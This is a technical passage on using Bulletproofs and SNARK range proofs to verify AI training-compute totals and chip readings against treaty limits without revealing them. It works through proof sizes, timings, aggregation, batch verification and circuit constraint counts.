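g^t̂ · h^τ_x = V^(z²) · g^δ(y,z) · T1^x · T2^(x²).

The right-hand side multiplies commitments to the parts of t(x). In the example, these parts are 44, −200, 675 and 1,550, which add up to the developer's t̂ of 2,069. The proof applies to the developer's actual margin because the equation uses V, the commitment that the verifier computed from the readings. If the developer had committed to a false t1 or t2 to hide a wrong constant term, the false quadratic and the true one would agree for at most two values of x.

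The verifier also needs to know that l(x) and r(x) come from the lists in A and S. It can build a commitment to them from A, S and public values, but there is an obstacle. The right list contains a_R multiplied by powers of y, and the developer had to commit to a_R before y existed. Docs.rs explains the solution, which is to change the fixed elements instead of the commitment. Raising H_i to the power a is the same as raising H_i^(1/c) to the power c·a. The verifier therefore replaces each H_i with H'_i = H_i^(1/y^(i−1)), and A becomes a commitment to a_R with the powers of y already in place. It then computes

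P = A · S^x · h^(−μ) · G^(−z·1) · H'^(z·y^n + z²·2^n),

which equals G^l(x) · H'^r(x) if the developer has been honest.

### How the inner-product argument shortens the proof

The developer could now finish by sending l(x) and r(x). The verifier would recompute P from them and check that their inner product is t̂. docs.rs' *Inner product proof* notes that this would leak nothing, since the masks already hide the bits. But the two lists together contain 2n numbers, or 4,096 bytes for a 64-bit range. The inner-product argument is used only to replace them with a much shorter proof.

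The argument halves the lists again and again. Call them a and b, and write a_lo and a_hi for the first and second halves of a. First, the verifier attaches the claimed inner product to P by multiplying P by Q^t̂, where Q is another fixed element raised to a random challenge. In each round, the verifier sends a new random challenge u, and the developer folds each list onto itself:

a' = u·a_lo + (1/u)·a_hi

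b' = (1/u)·b_lo + u·b_hi

In the example, a = (9, 4, 13, 4) and b = (11, 44, 70, 221). With u = 2, the folded lists are a' = (24.5, 10) and b' = (145.5, 464). (Modulo a prime, a half is also a whole number, so fractions cause no trouble.) The inner product of the folded lists is 8,204.75, while that of the original lists was 2,069. The difference comes from products of the first half of one list with the second half of the other:

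⟨a', b'⟩ = ⟨a, b⟩ + u²·⟨a_lo, b_hi⟩ + (1/u²)·⟨a_hi, b_lo⟩

= 2,069 + 4 · 1,514 + 319 / 4 = 8,204.75.

The verifier can't compute 1,514 or 319, because it doesn't have the lists. The developer therefore sends two group elements, L and R, before it learns u:

L = G_hi^a_lo · H'_lo^b_hi · Q^⟨a_lo, b_hi⟩

R = G_lo^a_hi · H'_hi^b_lo · Q^⟨a_hi, b_lo⟩

L contains the terms that folding multiplies by u², and R contains the terms that it divides by u². The verifier folds G and H' in a matching way and multiplies its commitment by L^(u²) · R^(1/u²). It now has a commitment of the same form to the folded lists, which are half as long, and their inner product.

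The developer has to send L and R before it learns u because otherwise it could choose them to cancel an error. For example, if it claimed an inner product of 2,100 instead of 2,069 and knew that u would be 2, it could put 1,506.25 in L instead of 1,514. Multiplying the reduction of 7.75 by 4 gives 31, which cancels the error. If L and R are already fixed, at most four values of u let a false claim pass.

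After log2(n) rounds, each list has one entry. The developer sends the two remaining numbers, and the verifier checks them against its final commitment. A 64-bit range takes six rounds, so the developer sends 12 group elements and 2 field elements, or 448 bytes, instead of the 4,096 bytes needed to send both lists in full.

Repeated halving works only if the number of bits is a power of two. A limit of 10^25 FLOP, counted in single FLOP, needs 84 bits, so the developer would use a 128-bit proof, which takes one more round than a 64-bit proof.

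### Why checking takes longer for wider ranges

Although the proof grows with the logarithm of n, the verifier's work grows in proportion to n itself. The verifier receives no long lists, but it still has to fold the 2n fixed elements down to two. For n = 4 and challenges u1 and u2, the four elements of G end up as

G1^(1/(u1·u2)) · G2^(u2/u1) · G3^(u1/u2) · G4^(u1·u2).

Every fixed element appears in this product, and every one has its own exponent.

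*A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* (Morais, Koens and colleagues, 2018) counts 4n exponentiations if the verifier folds the elements round by round. The verifier can instead wait until the end, work out the exponents from the challenges, and compute a single product of 2n powers. Computing a product of many powers together is much faster than computing each power separately. For 64 bits, the product has 128 fixed elements, the 12 from the rounds, and a few others.

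In benchmarks by Christ and colleagues, going from a 32-bit to a 64-bit range nearly doubles the proving time, from 6.3 to 12.0 milliseconds, and the verification time, from 1.37 to 2.51 milliseconds. The proof's size grows by only about a tenth.

This is also why Stanford University's page describes Bulletproofs as slower to verify than SNARKs. The difference matters most for large computations. A single compute total has a fixed width of 64 or 128 bits, so linear growth adds almost nothing to a regulator's verification time.

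### Proof size

The size of a proof follows from the list of messages.

| What the developer sends | Group elements | Field elements |
|---|---|---|
| A and S | 2 | 0 |
| T1 and T2 | 2 | 0 |
| t̂, τ_x and μ | 0 | 3 |
| L and R in each round | 2·log2(n) | 0 |
| The last two numbers | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 2·log2(n) + 4 | 5 |

For n = 64, the proof has 16 group elements and 5 field elements. At 32 bytes each, they take up 672 bytes. For n = 128, the proof has two more group elements and takes up 736 bytes. The proof does not include the commitment V, since the verifier computes it.

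A 128-bit proof is therefore a compact way to count individual FLOP exactly, if the software supports it. Splitting the margin into two 64-bit parts with separate proofs would take 1,344 bytes, plus commitments to the two parts.

Published sizes for the same proof differ slightly. Bünz and colleagues listed 675 bytes for 64 bits in their table of results but wrote 688 bytes in the text. The larger figure is the total for 16 group elements of 33 bytes each and 5 field elements of 32 bytes each. Some elliptic curves need the 33rd byte to record which of two possible points a group element is.

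### Proving and verifying times

In the same table, Bünz and colleagues reported 29 milliseconds to make a 64-bit proof and 3.9 milliseconds to verify it, on one thread of a processor running at 2 GHz. Later software is faster. In *Faster Bulletproofs with Ristretto and AVX2*, de Valence, Yun and Andreev verified a 64-bit proof in 1.15 milliseconds on an Intel desktop processor. Christ and colleagues also quote a benchmark of 6.5 milliseconds to prove and 0.94 milliseconds to verify, from a machine that used special processor instructions to speed up the curve arithmetic.

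Much of the variation comes from code quality. Morais and colleagues needed 52 milliseconds to verify a Bulletproof with their own trial implementation, and they list 3.3 milliseconds for an optimised implementation.

Even the slowest of these times would be trivial for a developer proving one total at the end of a months-long training run. They matter more if every chip reading needs a proof. At 29 milliseconds each, a billion proofs would take a single thread about 11 months, and verifying them at 3.9 milliseconds each would take about 45 days.

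### Transparent setup

The public parameters of a Bulletproof are g, h, the 2n elements in G and H, and the element behind Q. All of them can come from hashing a public phrase with a running number that changes for each element, so the setup is transparent and anyone can check it. *Bulletproofs+* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2022) adds that the verifier could choose the random string. That would suit a single regulator, but hashing a public phrase would suit a treaty with many verifiers, since no party gets to choose.

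The check matters because insecurely generated elements look much the same as secure ones. In Morais and colleagues' pseudocode, h comes from a public phrase, but the elements of G and H are random multiples of one known element. Anyone who ran it and kept the multiples would know how all these elements are related. They could then find many pairs of lists that fit the same commitment, and forge a proof for a number outside the range.

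### What the discrete logarithm assumption protects

Bulletproofs are sound only if the discrete logarithm assumption holds. A developer that could work out the exponents linking the fixed elements could open A to whatever lists the challenges required, and open V to a different margin.

Even someone with unlimited computing power would learn from the proof only that the margin is in range, as long as the developer's random numbers were truly random. A, S, T1 and T2 hide their contents as any Pedersen commitment does, and the random masks cover everything else the developer sends.

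If large quantum computers break the discrete logarithm assumption, a developer with one could make accepted proofs for totals far above the limit, so regulators would have to stop relying on new Bulletproofs. But the developer couldn't use the machine to recover old totals from published proofs. Old proofs would also still count as evidence if the verifier could show that it received them before such machines existed.

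This arrangement is better for a treaty than the reverse, because parties can replace a proof system that has become forgeable but can't take back leaked figures.

### Bulletproofs+

Bulletproofs+, by Chung and colleagues, is a shorter version of the same protocol. The original first masks the bits, then runs an inner-product argument that hides nothing by itself. This masking requires S, T1, T2, t̂, τ_x and μ. Bulletproofs+ instead builds the masking into the inner-product argument.

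Bulletproofs+ uses a *weighted* inner product, which multiplies each pair of entries by a power of the challenge y before adding them up. The powers of y that the original protocol attaches to the right list become part of this operation. The developer commits to the bits in A, as before, and the argument starts immediately with lists built from a_L, a_R and the challenges. Each L and R now includes its own random factor, so the folded lists stay hidden in every round. Nothing masks the last two entries, so the developer can't reveal them at the end. Instead, it proves that it knows them with a variant of the three-move protocol for showing knowledge of the values in a commitment, which takes two group elements and three field elements.

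The total is 2·log2(n) + 3 group elements and 3 field elements. For 64 bits, that is 18 elements, or 576 bytes, and for 128 bits the proof is 640 bytes. The saving is three elements, or 96 bytes, at any width. The setup is still transparent, and soundness still depends on the discrete logarithm assumption.

The effect on speed is less clear:

- Chung and colleagues found that proving was 9.7% faster for a single 32-bit number, while verification was 3.3% slower on average.
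- Noether, in *Bulletproofs+ in Monero*, measured the code written for Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides payment amounts. Proofs covering two to sixteen amounts were 0.5% to 1.6% faster to verify one at a time, and 5% to 11% faster in batches of 64.
- Tari, another blockchain project, found that its Bulletproofs+ library took 30% longer to make a proof than an established library for the original protocol, and about the same time to verify one.

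Differences this small and inconsistent probably have more to do with the programming than with the protocol. Shorter proofs are the reliable benefit.

Monero is the main user of Bulletproofs. According to Chung and colleagues, the original Bulletproofs cut a typical Monero transaction from 13 to 2.5 kilobytes in 2018, and Bulletproofs+ reduces it to 2.4. Monero switched to Bulletproofs+ in its August 2022 network upgrade, and Tari announced plans to do the same. The inner-product argument is also used outside range proofs. zkSecurity's *Breaking Down Bulletproofs* lists it as a component of the general proof systems behind the cryptocurrencies Mina and Zcash.

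Other researchers have since shortened the original proof in different ways. Bulletproofs++, for example, uses digits in a base larger than two and checks them against a table. Chung and colleagues leave open whether a transparent proof could be this short and also take only logarithmic time to verify.

Bulletproofs+ saves 96 bytes per proof, which would hardly matter to a developer filing one proof per training run. If a billion readings from a fleet each needed a separate proof, it would save 96 gigabytes, but the proofs would still take up 576 gigabytes.

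## What does aggregation save when there are many counters?

Aggregation proves many range statements in one short proof. For the fleet of 100,000 chips with 10,000 readings each, one Bulletproofs+ proof per chip would cut the total proof size from 576 gigabytes to about 147 megabytes.

### How many readings share one proof

Suppose the developer has m readings, v1 to vm, each with its own Pedersen commitment, V1 to Vm. The developer writes each reading as n bits and joins the lists end to end, so a_L now has n·m entries. The check that every entry is 0 or 1 works as before.

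The check that the bits add up to the right number has to change, because there are now m numbers. The verifier gives each reading its own power of the challenge z: z² for the first, z³ for the second, and so on up to z^(m+1). The right list becomes

r(X) = y^(nm) ∘ (a_R + z·1 + s_R·X) + (z²·2^n ‖ z³·2^n ‖ … ‖ z^(m+1)·2^n),

where y^(nm) is the list of the first n·m powers of y, and ‖ joins lists end to end. The constant term of the quadratic must now equal

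z²·v1 + z³·v2 + … + z^(m+1)·vm + δ(y, z),

with δ(y, z) = (z − z²)·⟨1, y^(nm)⟩ − (z³ + z⁴ + … + z^(m+2))·⟨1, 2^n⟩.

For example, the 2-bit readings 2 and 3 have bits (0, 1) and (1, 1), lowest first, so a_L = (0, 1, 1, 1). With y = 3 and z = 2, the unmasked left list is (−2, −1, −1, −1) and the right list is (5, 14, 26, 70). Their inner product is −120. The other side of the equation is 4·2 + 8·3 + δ, where δ = −2·40 − 24·3 = −152, so it equals 32 − 152 = −120 as well.

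Multiplying each reading by a different power of z stops one reading from cancelling another. Suppose an operator commits to readings of 9 and −4. If both were multiplied by the same power of z, the operator could pass the check with the bits of 5 and 0, since 9 − 4 = 5 + 0. With z² and z³, the two sides differ by 4z² − 4z³, which is zero only if z is 0 or 1.

From here the protocol runs as it does for a single number. The developer still sends one A, one S, one T1 and one T2, and the inner-product argument halves a list of n·m entries instead of n. Doubling the number of readings therefore adds one round, or two group elements. The proof has

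2·log2(nm) + 4 group elements and 5 field elements.

For 1,024 counters of 64 bits, n·m is 65,536, or 2^16. The aggregated proof has 36 group elements and 5 field elements, totaling 1,312 bytes. Separate proofs would take up 1,024 × 672 = 688,128 bytes.

Aggregation does not shrink the commitments. At 32 bytes each, 1,024 of them take up 32,768 bytes, 25 times the size of the proof. The verifier needs them all because its first check now raises each commitment to a different power of z. With only their product, it could check the total but not the separate readings.

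### Padding

Because of the halving, the number of 64-bit readings must be a power of two, so the developer adds dummy readings of 0 where needed to reach one. The verifier can add the dummies itself, since a commitment to 0 with randomness 0 is the number 1.

Padding adds almost nothing to the size of the proof, but it can add a lot of work. A fleet of 100,000 chips would need 131,072 places, which would take about 31% more work than the real readings require. The developer could avoid this by splitting the fleet into groups of 65,536, 32,768, 1,024, 512, 128 and 32, but the six proofs would total 8,000 bytes, compared with 1,760 for the single padded proof.

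Adding the margin to a proof for 1,024 readings makes 1,025 numbers, which must be padded to 2,048. This doubles the work to save about 600 bytes, so a separate proof for the margin is better unless the fleet's proof already has an unused place.

### Proof size barely grows, but proving time does

The measurements in the original paper follow this pattern. Bünz and colleagues timed aggregated proofs of 64-bit numbers on the same 2 GHz processor thread as their single proofs.

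| Numbers in the proof | Proof size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 675 bytes | 29 ms | 3.9 ms |
| 512 | 1,253 bytes | 12.2 s | 764 ms |

The proof for 512 numbers is less than twice as large as the proof for one, but takes about 420 times as long to make and about 196 times as long to verify. (One size in the paper's table looks like a slip. The entry for 8 numbers repeats the 932 bytes listed for 16, whereas the formula gives about 868.)

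Aggregation reduces proving time from 29 to about 24 milliseconds per number and verification time from 3.9 to about 1.5, because a long product of powers takes less time per power to compute than a short one. Gopalakrishna found a similar saving with 16 numbers, where one proof of 928 bytes replaced 10,752 bytes of separate proofs and roughly halved the total verification time. Making that proof took about 173 milliseconds, which Gopalakrishna considers too slow for a trading agent waiting on an answer, but a developer who reports once a month could wait much longer. At the rate in the table, a proof covering 100,000 counters would take one thread about 40 minutes without padding, or 52 with it.

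Memory could become a limit first. The fixed elements in G and H take up about 4 megabytes for 1,024 counters and 537 megabytes for 131,072 counters, not counting the prover's own lists.

Aggregation also restricts how the developer can report. The prover has to know every reading and its random number when it starts, so all the readings must exist by then, and nobody can merge finished proofs afterwards. A single out-of-range reading makes a valid proof impossible for the whole set, and if the developer sends an invalid proof anyway, the verifier can't tell which reading caused the failure.

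### Batch verification

In batch verification, one or more provers make separate proofs, and the verifier checks them together. Christ and colleagues point out that neither aggregation nor batch verification implies the other, although aggregated proofs often allow batching too.

It works because the same fixed elements appear in every Bulletproof. The verifier can merge the final checks of a proof into one equation, in which a product of powers must equal 1. Call the fixed elements F1, F2 and so on, and call the elements that belong only to proof i P_i1, P_i2 and so on. The equation for proof i is

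E_i = F1^(e_i1) · F2^(e_i2) · … · P_i1^(f_i1) · P_i2^(f_i2) · … = 1,

where the verifier works out all the exponents from the proof and its challenges. To check k proofs, the verifier picks a random weight w_i for each and tests a single equation:

E_1^(w_1) · E_2^(w_2) · … · E_k^(w_k) = 1.

F1 appears in every factor, so the verifier adds up the exponents of F1, w_1·e_11 + w_2·e_21 + … + w_k·e_k1, and raises F1 to the sum once. Adding and multiplying exponents takes far less computation than raising group elements to powers.

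Without the weights, errors could cancel. Two false proofs whose products came to g^5 and g^(−5) would pass together, since g^5 · g^(−5) = 1. With weights, the combined result is g^(5·(w_1 − w_2)), which is 1 only if the weights are equal. The verifier must choose the weights after receiving the proofs. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), which uses the same method to check contributions to a jointly trained model, notes that weighting gives a cheating prover a small extra chance of success. With random 128-bit weights, that chance is about 1 in 2^128.

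According to *Bulletproofs: Faster Rangeproofs and Much More*, a post by the bitcoin company Blockstream, the verifier computes 147 powers for a 64-bit proof, and 130 of them use fixed elements. In the protocol, the fixed elements are the 128 in G and H, plus g and h, and the other 17 are V, A, S, T1, T2 and the 12 elements from the halving rounds. A batch of k proofs therefore takes 130 + 17k powers instead of 147k. For 1,000 proofs, that is 17,130 instead of 147,000.

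In practice, the saving is about as large as we would expect from this count. Bünz and colleagues reported that the average time to check a proof in a large batch was 0.45 to 0.47 milliseconds, down from 3.9. Blockstream reported checking a thousand proofs in 239 milliseconds.

If a batch fails, the verifier knows only that at least one proof in it is bad. It can split the batch in half, test each half, and continue with any half that fails. For one bad proof among 1,024, this takes ten rounds of splitting. The verifier can then identify the chip whose proof is bad, which it could not do with one aggregated proof.

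### Combining the two

A developer with many counters can use both aggregation, which mainly saves space, and batching, which mainly saves the verifier's time. The counts below are for 1,024 readings of 64 bits each.

| Arrangement | Size of the proofs | Powers the verifier computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 separate proofs, checked one by one | 688,128 bytes | 150,528 |
| 1,024 separate proofs, checked as a batch | 688,128 bytes | 17,538 |
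| 64 proofs of 16 readings, checked as a batch | 59,392 bytes | 4,610 |
| One proof of 1,024 readings | 1,312 bytes | 132,134 |

The single large proof is by far the smallest, but checking it requires computing more than seven times as many powers as checking the batch of separate proofs. Each of its 65,536 bits has its own two fixed elements, so there is little to share. Proofs for groups of 16 counters reuse the same 2,048 elements in G and H 64 times, and together they take up less than a tenth of the space of separate proofs.

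The best arrangement depends on whether storage or time is scarcer. One large proof makes sense on a blockchain, where storage is expensive. A regulator with an ordinary server could easily store 59 kilobytes of separate proofs and would get its answer sooner, though even the slowest arrangement in the table takes only about four seconds.

### A million chips reporting every hour

The work of verification becomes noticeable when a large fleet reports often. A million chips that each make one proof an hour produce 24 million proofs a day.

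- At 672 bytes each, the proofs take up about 16 gigabytes a day. The commitments add 768 megabytes.
- At 3.9 milliseconds each, checking them one by one would take a single core 26 hours, so it would fall further behind every day.
- At 0.45 milliseconds each, batch verification takes the same core three hours.
- If the server that hosts each chip makes that chip's proofs, it spends about 0.7 seconds a day on them. A central prover would need about eight cores working all the time.

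This load is manageable without aggregation. If the verifier is willing to wait until the end of the day, each host can combine a chip's 24 readings, padded to 32, into one 992-byte proof. The proofs then take up about 1 gigabyte a day instead of 16, and a batch check needs about an eighth as many powers.

Aggregating further, into one hourly proof for the whole fleet, would bring little benefit. Each proof would be only 1,952 bytes, so a day's proofs would fit in 47 kilobytes, but the verifier would still receive 768 megabytes of commitments a day. Someone would also have to gather a million readings and their random numbers in one place, and each proof would take about seven core-hours to compute.

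### Several provers who keep their readings from one another

A proof can also cover readings that belong to different companies. Suppose three cloud companies share a limit, and none wants the others to know how much compute it sold. Bünz and colleagues describe a protocol in which they make one aggregated proof together without revealing their numbers. The Rust library documented on docs.rs implements it. A coordinator, which can be one of the companies, combines their messages:

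1. Each company commits to its own bits and masks, using its own section of the fixed elements. It sends its A and S to the coordinator, which multiplies all the A's together and all the S's together.
2. The coordinator hashes the results to get y and z and sends these to everyone.
3. Each company sends its T1 and T2. The coordinator multiplies these too, and hashes again to get x.
4. Each company sends its part of t̂, τ_x and μ, and its masked sections of the lists l and r.
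5. The coordinator adds up the numbers, joins the lists end to end, and runs the inner-product argument by itself.

The masks hide the bits from the coordinator, as they would from a verifier. The number of rounds is fixed, but each company must send two full lists, about 4 kilobytes for every 64-bit number. In a second version, the companies also run the halving rounds together. Their messages then grow only with the logarithm of the list's length, but so does the number of rounds.

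The privacy of this protocol is *honest-but-curious*, meaning that it holds if all participants follow the steps, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages. A dishonest coordinator could pretend that a company's answer got lost and ask for another at a different x. Answering both times with the same masks would expose the bits, so each company should refuse to do so. The companies can't make a false proof pass, even if they all collude, because the verifier checks the result like any other Bulletproof.

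The protocol proves that each company's number is in range. To check a shared limit directly, the companies would have to prove that the margin between the limit and their combined total is in range, but nobody knows that margin, so they can't write down its bits for the proof. A simple solution is to divide the limit into quotas. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, three companies might take quotas of 5, 3 and 2 × 10^24, and each would prove that its own use is non-negative and within its quota. If all the proofs pass, the combined total is within the limit.

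A group can fail a quota check even when its total is within the limit. If the companies used 5.2, 1.5 and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, their total of 7.9 × 10^24 would be well below the limit, but the first company would have exceeded its quota. It could buy some of the second company's allowance without revealing how much. The two would publish a commitment to the amount. The verifier would treat both quotas as commitments, multiplying the first company's by the published commitment and dividing the second's by it. The second company would still have to prove that its use fits within its remaining quota.

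Once there are quotas, the joint protocol probably isn't worth the coordination it requires. Three companies with two statements each would need six separate proofs, totaling 4,032 bytes, while a joint proof padded to eight statements would take 864 bytes. But separate proofs hide the readings just as well, need no coordination, and let each company file when it is ready. Joint proofs are more attractive on blockchains, where a block may hold payments from thousands of strangers. Even there, Christ and colleagues describe aggregation across provers as harder and less studied than aggregation by a single prover.

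### Checking rates as well as totals

Energy metering raises a similar problem, and the performance of one system for it has been measured on thousands of readings. *Privacy-Preserving Control of Partitioned Energy Resources* (Laufer, Levis and Rajagopal, 2024) describes Weft, which lets households share a large battery without showing its operator when they use power. Each household sends a schedule of charging and discharging for the day ahead. Weft checks that no entry exceeds the household's maximum power and that the running sum stays between zero and the household's share of the battery.

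For AI chips, the equivalent would be a cap on FLOP per hour and a limit on the total. The running sum is easier to check for compute than for a battery. Weft has to check a battery's balance at every step because it can go up and down, but a compute total never falls, so if the last value is within the limit, all the earlier ones were too. The verifier would need a range proof for each hourly reading and one for the final margin.

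In Weft, the household splits each value into two random-looking shares instead of starting from a published commitment. It sends one share to a server run by the battery's operator and the other to a server run by an independent organisation. Modulo 101, for example, a reading of 15 could be split into 62 and 54, which add up to 116, or 15 after subtracting 101. Either share alone reveals nothing. Each server can add up its shares, and the two can combine their sums to get the total without seeing the readings.

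Laufer and colleagues tested three ways to prove that the shared values are in range:

- *Bit-splitting*: the household sends shares of every bit, with a proof that each bit is 0 or 1.
- *Sorting*: the household adds every permitted value to its list, sorts it, and proves that neighbouring entries differ by 0 or 1. If the range is 0 to 4 and the readings are 2, 4 and 2, the sorted list is 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4. The servers check that it starts at 0, ends at 4 and contains all the readings.
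- *A Bulletproofs variant*: each server makes a Pedersen commitment to its share, and multiplying the two gives a commitment to the reading. The household then proves that it is in range. Two 64-bit shares can add up to the reading plus 2^64, so the proof includes an extra bit for the carry.

For 5,760 readings, one every 15 seconds for a day, the costs were as follows.

| Method | Computing time | Memory | Data sent |
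|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-splitting | 0.13 s | 105 kB | 723 kB |
| Sorting | 0.04 s | 638 kB | 343 kB |
| Bulletproofs variant | 34.71 s | 262 MB | 24 kB |

The Bulletproofs variant sends about a thirtieth as much data as bit-splitting but takes 267 times as long. Almost all of its 24 kilobytes must be the readings, since 5,760 values of 4 bytes come to 23 kilobytes. A server in a data centre could easily spend 35 seconds a day on the proofs, but a small monitoring device attached to a chip would not have enough memory. Bit-splitting would fit on such a device. Laufer and colleagues ran it on a 64 MHz microcontroller, which proved a schedule of 4,000 values in four and a half minutes using less than 96 kilobytes of memory.

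Sorting is the fastest method, but it suits only narrow ranges because it needs a list of every permitted value. The list for a 64-bit range would be far too long, so chips would have to report in coarse units. Lookup arguments also compare readings with a list of permitted values, but they can handle wide numbers by splitting them into pieces.

Weft also requires participants to trust more people. Readings stay private as long as at least one of the two servers is honest, but the range checks are reliable only if both are, because a dishonest server can change the total by altering its shares. With published Pedersen commitments and ordinary Bulletproofs, privacy does not depend on any server, and anyone can check the proof.

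A national regulator might accept Weft's arrangement if it ran one server and an auditor it trusted ran the other. The arrangement would work poorly for a treaty, because if two rival states each ran a server, either could falsify the result, and a third state would have no proof to check.

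## How do SNARKs check a range bit by bit?

The Bulletproofs described so far show only that committed numbers are in range. A single SNARK can show this along with anything else a developer can write as a circuit, such as a check of each chip's signature. The range check is one of the simplest parts of the circuit.

### The constraints for a 64-bit margin

In the simplest kind of circuit, each constraint contains one multiplication and as many additions as the designer likes. To show that a margin m fits in n bits, the prover fills in n extra values, b0 to b(n−1), and the circuit requires each one to be a bit and their weighted sum to be m. For the 4-bit margin of 11 used earlier, the constraints are:

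- b0 · (b0 − 1) = 0
- b1 · (b1 − 1) = 0
- b2 · (b2 − 1) = 0
- b3 · (b3 − 1) = 0
- b0 + 2·b1 + 4·b2 + 8·b3 = m

The prover sets the bits to 1, 1, 0 and 1, and all five equations hold. As in a Bulletproof, no choice of bits satisfies them for a margin of −1.

An n-bit check therefore takes n + 1 constraints, which is 65 for a 64-bit margin and 85 for an exact 84-bit margin. In Circom, a popular language for writing circuits, developers usually do this with a ready-made component called Num2Bits.

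### Comparing two hidden numbers

Circuits often compare two numbers instead of checking a margin. The LessThan component in Circom's standard library returns 1 if a is less than b and 0 otherwise. It computes a + 2^n − b, splits the result into n + 1 bits, and reads the top bit. If a is less than b, the result is below 2^n and the top bit is 0.

Suppose n = 4 and the limit is 10, so the total has to be less than 11. A total of 8 gives 8 + 16 − 11 = 13, or 01101 in binary, and the top bit is 0. A total of 12 gives 17, or 10001, and the top bit is 1.

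For 64-bit numbers, this takes one check for each of 65 bits, one weighted sum, one equation for the output, and one more requiring the output to be 1. That is 68 constraints, slightly more than checking the margin directly. A comparator is more useful when the circuit also uses the result elsewhere, for example to accept a total above the limit if the developer has a licence.

Comparators are easy to misuse. Trail of Bits (2023), a security company, gives the example of a user who has no tokens but asks to withdraw p − 1, where p is the prime modulus of the circuit's arithmetic. The circuit checks that the withdrawal is less than the balance plus 1, so it computes 2^64 + (p − 1) − 1. Modulo p, this is 2^64 − 2, whose top bit is 0, so the circuit accepts the withdrawal. A committed total of −1 would pass under any compute limit in the same way. To prevent this, the circuit also has to check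 that its inputs are in range, which takes another 65 constraints for the total.

Designers also forget to constrain a comparator's output. zkSecurity's *Common Circom Pitfalls and How to Dodge Them, Part 2* describes a library that used ten comparators to check that public keys were in range but never required their outputs to be 1. A dishonest prover could use an out-of-range key and still make a valid proof. The fix was to add a constraint that the ten outputs sum to 10. Circom's "<" operator doesn't help, because it only affects how the prover's software fills in values and adds no constraint to the circuit.

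The bit width also has a maximum. Modulo 13, 1 and 14 are the same number, and both fit in four bits, so a prover could write that number as 0001 or 1110 and thus choose the top bit. Circom's default prime has 254 bits, and RareSkills' *AliasCheck and Num2Bits_strict in Circomlib* explains that LessThan does not accept inputs wider than 252 bits, to avoid this problem. An 87-bit margin is well below that limit, but the problem arises in systems with smaller primes.

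### Opening the commitment

So far the circuit shows only that the prover knows some number in range. To connect that number to the published commitment, the circuit must take m and the randomness r, recompute Com(m, r), and require the result to equal the commitment. This can take far more computation than checking the bits.

Computing a Pedersen commitment, g^m · h^r, takes two exponentiations. A standard method processes each exponent three bits at a time. For every three bits, it uses 3 constraints to pick one of eight precomputed group elements and 6 to multiply it into the result. A 64-bit m and a 252-bit r need about 950 constraints in total. Splitting r into bits adds 252, so checking the opening takes about 1,200 constraints, more than 18 times as many as the range check.

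That count assumes an elliptic curve whose coordinates are elements of the circuit's own field. A commitment on ristretto255, which Gopalakrishna's trading agents use, would not meet this condition in most SNARKs, so the circuit would have to imitate arithmetic modulo a different prime, which takes many times more work. If chips are going to sign commitments that a SNARK will later open, the chip designers should choose a curve that suits the SNARK.

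Committing with a hash function designed for circuits takes fewer constraints. Ordinary hash functions shuffle individual bits, which takes many equations to express. The hash function Poseidon works directly on field elements, mostly by raising them to the fifth power, which takes 3 multiplications. Hashing m and r together requires about 80 of these fifth powers, or about 240 constraints. *Poseidon*, the paper that introduced the function, reports up to eight times fewer constraints per bit than the Pedersen hash, which is built from the same kind of exponentiations as a Pedersen commitment.

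For a single total, the choice between Pedersen and Poseidon commitments makes little difference to speed. Christ and colleagues needed 33.6 milliseconds to prove a 64-bit range with Pedersen and 34.5 with Poseidon, so fixed overheads probably dominate at that size. The choice matters more when a circuit opens thousands of commitments. The drawback of Poseidon is that a verifier can't multiply two hashes to get a commitment to the sum of their values, so the circuit has to do the addition.

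### Adding up 1,024 readings

Addition inside a circuit is almost free. Because a constraint can contain any number of additions, the circuit can replace m in the last equation with the limit minus all the readings:

b0 + 2·b1 + 4·b2 + … + 2^63·b63 = T − s1 − s2 − … − s1024.

The sum takes no extra constraints. Nearly all the work is in opening the commitments and checking that each reading is in range.

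| Task, for 1,024 readings of 64 bits | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Adding up the readings | 0 |
| Checking the margin | 65 |
| Checking the range of every reading | 66,560 |
| Opening 1,024 Poseidon commitments | about 246,000 |
| Opening 1,024 Pedersen commitments | about 1.2 million |

One way to avoid most of this is for trusted chips to sign Pedersen commitments to their readings. The verifier can then multiply the commitments outside the circuit, so the circuit only has to open the product and check the margin. Those two steps take about 1,265 constraints, however many chips there are.

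If one server holds all the readings, it can put them in a single Poseidon commitment. Three 64-bit readings fit in one field element, so 1,024 readings and a random number take up 343 elements. Hashing them two at a time takes about 41,000 constraints, a sixth as many as separate commitments need. Packing the readings takes only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so it adds almost no constraints.

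### How the proof system changes the count

These counts apply to Groth16, a widely used SNARK whose proofs consist of three group elements. Other systems have different rules for what a single constraint can express.

PLONK and similar proof systems arrange the circuit as a table, with an equation linking a few cells in each row. A basic row can add or multiply only two numbers, so a weighted sum of 64 bits takes 63 rows on top of the 64 for the bit checks. Adding up 1,024 readings takes about 1,000 more rows, which is few compared with the number needed for their range checks.

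Designers can make up for this with custom gates, which are rows with more cells and a more complicated equation. For example, a gate can check a digit d between 0 and 3 with the equation

d · (d − 1) · (d − 2) · (d − 3) = 0.

Each base-4 digit covers two bits. A row that checks four digits covers eight bits, so a 64-bit margin takes about 8 rows instead of 127. Wider digits need equations of higher degree, which slow the prover's work on each row. Many newer systems look up digits in a table instead.

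### Totals too large for the field

Proof systems built from hash functions instead of elliptic curves can use much smaller primes, such as 2^31 − 1 or 2^64 − 2^32 + 1, which ordinary processors can work with faster. An 84-bit total doesn't fit in either field, so the circuit has to split it into limbs, which are pieces of fixed width, and add them column by column, as in long addition.

With 16-bit limbs, each column counts in units 65,536 times larger than the one before. Suppose the total is 508,752, the margin is 619,824 and the limit is 1,128,576. The circuit checks that the total and the margin add up to the limit:

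| | High limb | Low limb |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 7 | 50,000 |
| Margin | 9 | 30,000 |
| Carry from the low limb | 1 | |
| Limit | 17 | 14,464 |

The low limbs add up to 80,000, which is too large for 16 bits. The prover supplies a carry c, and the circuit requires

50,000 + 30,000 = 14,464 + 65,536·c and c · (c − 1) = 0.

Only c = 1 works, so the high limbs must satisfy 7 + 9 + 1 = 17, with no carry left over. If the total exceeded the limit, no margin made of non-negative limbs could satisfy both equations.

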